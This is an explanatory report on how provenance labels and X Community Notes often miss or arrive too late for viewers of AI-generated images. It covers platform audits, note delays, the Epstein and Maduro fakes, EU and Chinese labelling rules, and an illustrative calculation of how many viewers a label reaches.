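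On current evidence, the experiments on text are a reasonable starting point for predicting how people respond to corrections of false images. AI images have not consistently persuaded people more than text, and repetition raises belief in both. The one direct comparison of fact-checks found no difference between formats, but it was too small to rule out a moderate difference. Most of the evidence concerns fact-checks that addressed the claim, so it is a weaker guide to the effect of provenance labels alone.

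The clearest practical difference between images and text may be how easily a correction gets separated from what it corrects. A written retraction usually names the false claim, so a reader who remembers the retraction also remembers what it corrected. The label "AI-generated" doesn't identify the picture it was attached to. Someone who saves or forwards the image without the label keeps the false content without its correction, and has to remember the label the next time she sees the image.

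## When labels reach people on real platforms

On large platforms, many AI-generated images never get a label. Notes from volunteers usually appear after most of a post's audience has seen it, and X notifies only the earlier viewers who liked, reposted or replied to the post. Many people who see an unlabeled AI-generated image therefore never see a label for it later.

### Labels missing after upload

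Auditors have tested platforms by posting images and videos they had generated with AI. The news site Indicator published 516 such posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks in the autumn of 2025. The platforms labelled 169 of them, about a third. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools.

Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. In September, *Drowning in AI Slop* tested 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street, made with ten tools. The researchers uploaded all 17 to three platforms and only the videos to YouTube. After 24 hours, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads.

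| Platform | Labelled in March 2026 | Labelled in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 82% (14 of 17) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | not tested |
| TikTok | about 33% | 59% (10 of 17) |
| X | not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| YouTube | about 50% | 63% (5 of 8) |

Instagram went from the worst result to the best in six months. Some of that improvement may be real, but the two tests used different tools and 17 files is a small sample.

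Both tests used files fresh from the generator, which are the easiest kind to recognise. *Drowning in AI Slop* also examined 500 ordinary public posts by hand. Searches for words such as "flood" and "war" found 43 deepfakes, which the paper defines as synthetic scenes realistic enough for viewers to take for real. Only 14 of the 43 had a platform label. Deepfakes across the whole sample had a median of 160,000 views.

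Viewers can also miss a label that a platform has applied. On Instagram, 40% of the labels in a larger sample of posts appeared only in the post's description, which takes a click or two to open. On YouTube the figure was 18%.

The audits show how often labels are missing, but not how often they are late. In the September test, a label that appeared after 23 hours counted as a success, although most of a real post's audience might already have seen it by then. Platforms also seem to have added labels to some posts long after publication.

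### How an image loses its record

Platforms commonly compress or resize uploaded images, which creates a new file that lacks any metadata the platform doesn't copy over. When the September researchers downloaded their own test posts, most of the original records were gone, but the signals that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools look for had survived.

Someone who saves a synthetic image from one platform and posts it on another is therefore likely to upload a file without the record the second platform checks for. In the test, only TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into downloaded files.

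A platform can also fail to read metadata that is still in the image file. Meta AI marks its images with a field from a standard maintained by the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), an industry body. According to IPTC, Instagram recognised some of these images in Indicator's March audit, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

Watermarks last longer, but editing can damage them. In January 2026, after US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, a fake photograph of the capture circulated with a date stamp and added grain. The European Broadcasting Union found Google's watermark in only small areas of the image (*Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated*). An expert told Full Fact, which checked another picture of Maduro, that heavy editing can remove the watermark completely.

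### How long a community note takes

When automatic labelling fails, other users may add a notice. On X, volunteers propose community notes and other volunteers rate them. A note appears under the post only if raters who have often disagreed in their past ratings find it helpful. This guards against one-sided notes, but it takes time.

The best measurements come from *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2026), which covers posts from October 2022 to June 2024. Among notes that appeared, the median delay after the post was 18.1 hours and the average was 62.9 hours. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) gives similar figures, a median of 15.3 hours and an average of 65.7.

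Posts spread much faster than notes appear. On average, posts in Chuai and colleagues' data received half of their first 36 hours' reposts within 6.25 hours. If the number of reposts still to come had kept halving every 6.25 hours, about 87% of reposts would have come before a note with the median delay. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites a similar figure from earlier research, which found that notes became visible after roughly 80% of a post's engagement.

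People take longer to propose notes on AI-generated images than on other misleading images. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) analysed more than 66,000 notes on posts with images. The median time to a first proposed note was 11.7 hours for AI-generated images, compared with 9.4 for genuine images with misleading captions and 8.5 for edited ones. Only 30.5% of the posts with AI-generated images had a note that reached a verdict, and some of those notes were judged unhelpful. AI-generated images were also 1.56 times as common among the most viral posts as among all posts in the data, so the slowest notes tend to be on posts that spread unusually widely.

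Not all of these notes are provenance labels. About 61% of the notes on AI-generated images mentioned AI. The rest challenged the post in other ways, for example by pointing to evidence that contradicted it.

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI systems that propose notes, while people still do the rating. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report that the number of notes appearing each day has risen by 86% since then. The researchers work on Community Notes at X's parent company.

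These systems write quickly, but they receive a post only after users have signalled that it might be misleading, for instance by requesting a note or asking X's chatbot whether the post is true. The median post was about three hours old when it appeared in the broadest list of candidate posts, and about ten hours old in the narrowest list, which requires more requests.

Once written, notes by AI writers took a median of 6.0 hours to get a verdict, and notes by people took 6.3, according to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*. Adding medians gives only a rough total, but a three-hour wait followed by six hours of rating would be longer than the 6.25 hours in which an average post gets half its reposts.

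Volunteers' time is now the bottleneck. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 people and AI systems submitted 1.59 times as many notes as in the previous six months, while ratings per note fell by 35%. The total number of ratings therefore hardly changed (1.59 × 0.65 ≈ 1.03).

Notes can also disappear, and anyone who sees the image after that gets no label either. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 30.2% of 43,782 notes that had appeared under posts later vanished as more ratings came in.

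### What a note does to a post's spread

Chuai and colleagues compared posts that received a visible note with similar posts that did not, before and after the note appeared. Over the next 12 hours, notes reduced reposts by 61.2%. The reduction grew from 36.3% in the first hour to 67.4% in the twelfth. It was smaller for posts with pictures or videos.

The reduction over the full first 36 hours was much smaller, an average of 14.9% per post, because most reposts had happened before the notes appeared. The total number of reposts fell a little more, by about 19%, from a predicted 2,222 per post to 1,792. The researchers estimate that notes would have prevented 52.3% of reposts if every note had appeared two hours after posting. Notes that appeared more than 24 hours after posting made no significant difference to the total.

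Notes also nearly doubled the odds that the author would delete the post. Deletion protects people who have not yet seen the image, but anyone who saw it earlier and goes back to check will find neither the image nor the correction.

### Who gets a late notice

Since 2023, X has notified people who engaged with a post before a Community Note appeared on it, according to Social Media Today. X notifies people who liked, reposted or replied to the post, and only once the note has been visible for 24 hours, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts that receive a Community Note*. Notes take a median of 18.1 hours to appear, so a typical notification would arrive about 42 hours after the post.

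The wait probably prevents some notifications about notes that soon disappear. But people who only looked at the image get no notification, even if they believed it.

In July 2026 Musk announced that X would also send these people a direct message, which is harder to overlook. Meta has also added alerts for corrected posts to its own community notes, according to *Meta adds new features to Community Notes fact checks*.

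No published evidence appears to show whether any of these notices change what people believe. The experiments on late tags give some reason for optimism, but everyone in them was shown the tag within minutes. A notification two days later competes for attention with everything else on the phone, and its recipient may not remember the post.

### Jeffrey Epstein in Tel Aviv

A fake photograph of Jeffrey Epstein, who died in 2019, shows how an image can spread without its label. On 1 February 2026, someone posted it to a Reddit forum for AI images. The image showed a man resembling Epstein walking in Tel Aviv and carried the logo of Gemini, Google's chatbot. People who saw it there effectively had a concurrent label.

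By 5 February, cropped copies without the logo were circulating on X as evidence that Epstein was alive. One post reached 5 million views and another 5.5 million. PolitiFact took a screenshot of the image on 6 February for a fact-check that traced it to Reddit.

The fact-check came five days after the original and about a day after the two large posts, which is quick for this kind of work. Yet those two posts alone had 10.5 million views, and the image was also spreading on Facebook, TikTok, Instagram and Threads. A UK parliamentary briefing from January 2026, cited in *Drowning in AI Slop*, found that X had no measures specifically for labelling AI content apart from community notes.

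An image can also return long after its correction. Several fakes appeared within hours of Maduro's capture on 3 January. The Sun Malaysia reports that the monitoring company NewsGuard counted more than 14 million views on X in under two days for seven fabricated or misrepresented pictures and videos. Another AI image supposedly showed Maduro in a solitary cell. The fact-checking site Colombia Check exposed it in January, but in March several Taiwanese news outlets published it as real, with no label, according to Annie Lab (2026). A simple search might have found the correction.

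EBU's *How AI fakes outpaced reality in the Maduro raid* concludes that people need verification when they see an image, not hours later. That would help new viewers, but not people who have already seen the image.

### What the law requires about timing

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to prohibiting late labels. Article 50 requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable form. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must clearly disclose that it is artificial, no later than when a person is first exposed to it.

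These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that a law adopted that summer postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 but left the substance of the transparency rules unchanged. Generators already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. The Slovenian regulator AKOS points out that this grace period did not cover the duty to disclose deepfakes.

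The European Commission adopted guidelines on Article 50 in July, and a voluntary code of practice includes standard EU icons for AI content. According to the law firm Cobalt, nobody has to mark content already in circulation before 2 August, although the Commission recommends doing so where technically feasible.

The rule on first exposure has two large gaps. It exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, which may include many of those who post synthetic images. It also applies only to the person who used the AI system, so on a plain reading it doesn't cover a stranger who crops out a logo and reposts the result. If the Epstein picture had appeared after the grace period ended in December, Google would have had to mark it, but it isn't clear that the Reddit user or the accounts on X would have had to disclose anything. Article 50 also doesn't require anyone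 to contact people who saw an unlabelled copy.

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as risks to elections. The Act lists prominent markings on deepfakes as one possible measure but does not require them. The Commission's 2024 guidelines on elections recommend that labels stay attached when people share the content again. *Drowning in AI Slop* found that most platforms fall short of this because they rarely embed their label in the file that people download.

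China gives platforms a more direct duty. Under measures in force since September 2025, a platform must check uploaded files for metadata showing that AI made them, and add a visible notice if it finds any. If the metadata is missing but the platform detects other signs of AI generation, it must mark the content as suspected AI-generated. These rules cover copies posted by strangers, which Article 50 largely misses. However, this notice too helps only people who see the post after the platform adds it.

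### How many viewers a label protects

A label's effect depends heavily on how many viewers it reaches. In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, 1,000 people see a synthetic image, 70% of them before the label appears. A notification or fact-check later reaches 20% of those early viewers. The label therefore reaches 300 people on time and 140 late, and the other 560 never see it.

If residual influence is 0.25 for both groups, the label removes three-quarters of the effect on 440 people:

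1,000 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) × (1 − 0.25) = 330

The label's total benefit is therefore the same as if it had completely freed 330 of the 1,000 people from the image's influence and left 670 fully influenced. But all 440 people the label affects might instead keep a quarter of the image's influence, in which case nobody would be fully protected.

| Illustrative scenario | People the label reaches | Equivalent number protected, residual influence 0 | Residual influence 0.25 | Residual influence 0.5 |
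|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% see the image first, none reached later | 300 | 300 | 225 | 150 |
| 70% see the image first, 20% of them reached later | 440 | 440 | 330 | 220 |
| 70% see the image first, 40% of them reached later | 580 | 580 | 435 | 290 |
| 50% see the image first, 20% of them reached later | 600 | 600 | 450 | 300 |

Even a perfect label would leave more than half of the viewers in the second scenario unprotected. Starting from the equivalent of 330 people protected, a platform could protect 35 more by making the late label perfectly effective, 105 more by sending the same imperfect label to twice as many early viewers, or 120 more by labelling the image early enough that only half of the audience sees it without the label first.

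The calculation leaves out people who never see the image because the label slowed its spread. If the label reduced the audience by 15%, roughly the average effect of notes on reposts, about 1,176 people would have seen the image without the label. The image has no residual influence on the 176 people who did not see it, so slower spread could account for a large part of a label's benefit.

### What platform data leave out

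Platforms record views, likes, reposts and deletions, but not what people believe, so the residual influence in this example has to be invented. A person may decide not to repost an image that carries a note because she no longer believes the image, or because reposting it would make her look foolish. She may also stop sharing it but still think less of the person it shows, as many viewers of flagged deepfakes did.

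Chuai and colleagues measured reposts after a note appeared, and most of these presumably came from people who had just encountered the post. The measure leaves out people who saw the image in the first hour and scrolled on, whether they still believe it or have forgotten it.

X could study some of these people using its existing notifications. It could randomly withhold the notification from a small share of users who liked a post before its note appeared, then ask both groups a week later about the event and the people involved. The difference between their answers would show whether the late notice had any effect. To measure how much the post still influenced people after the notice, X would also need to survey similar users who never saw the post.
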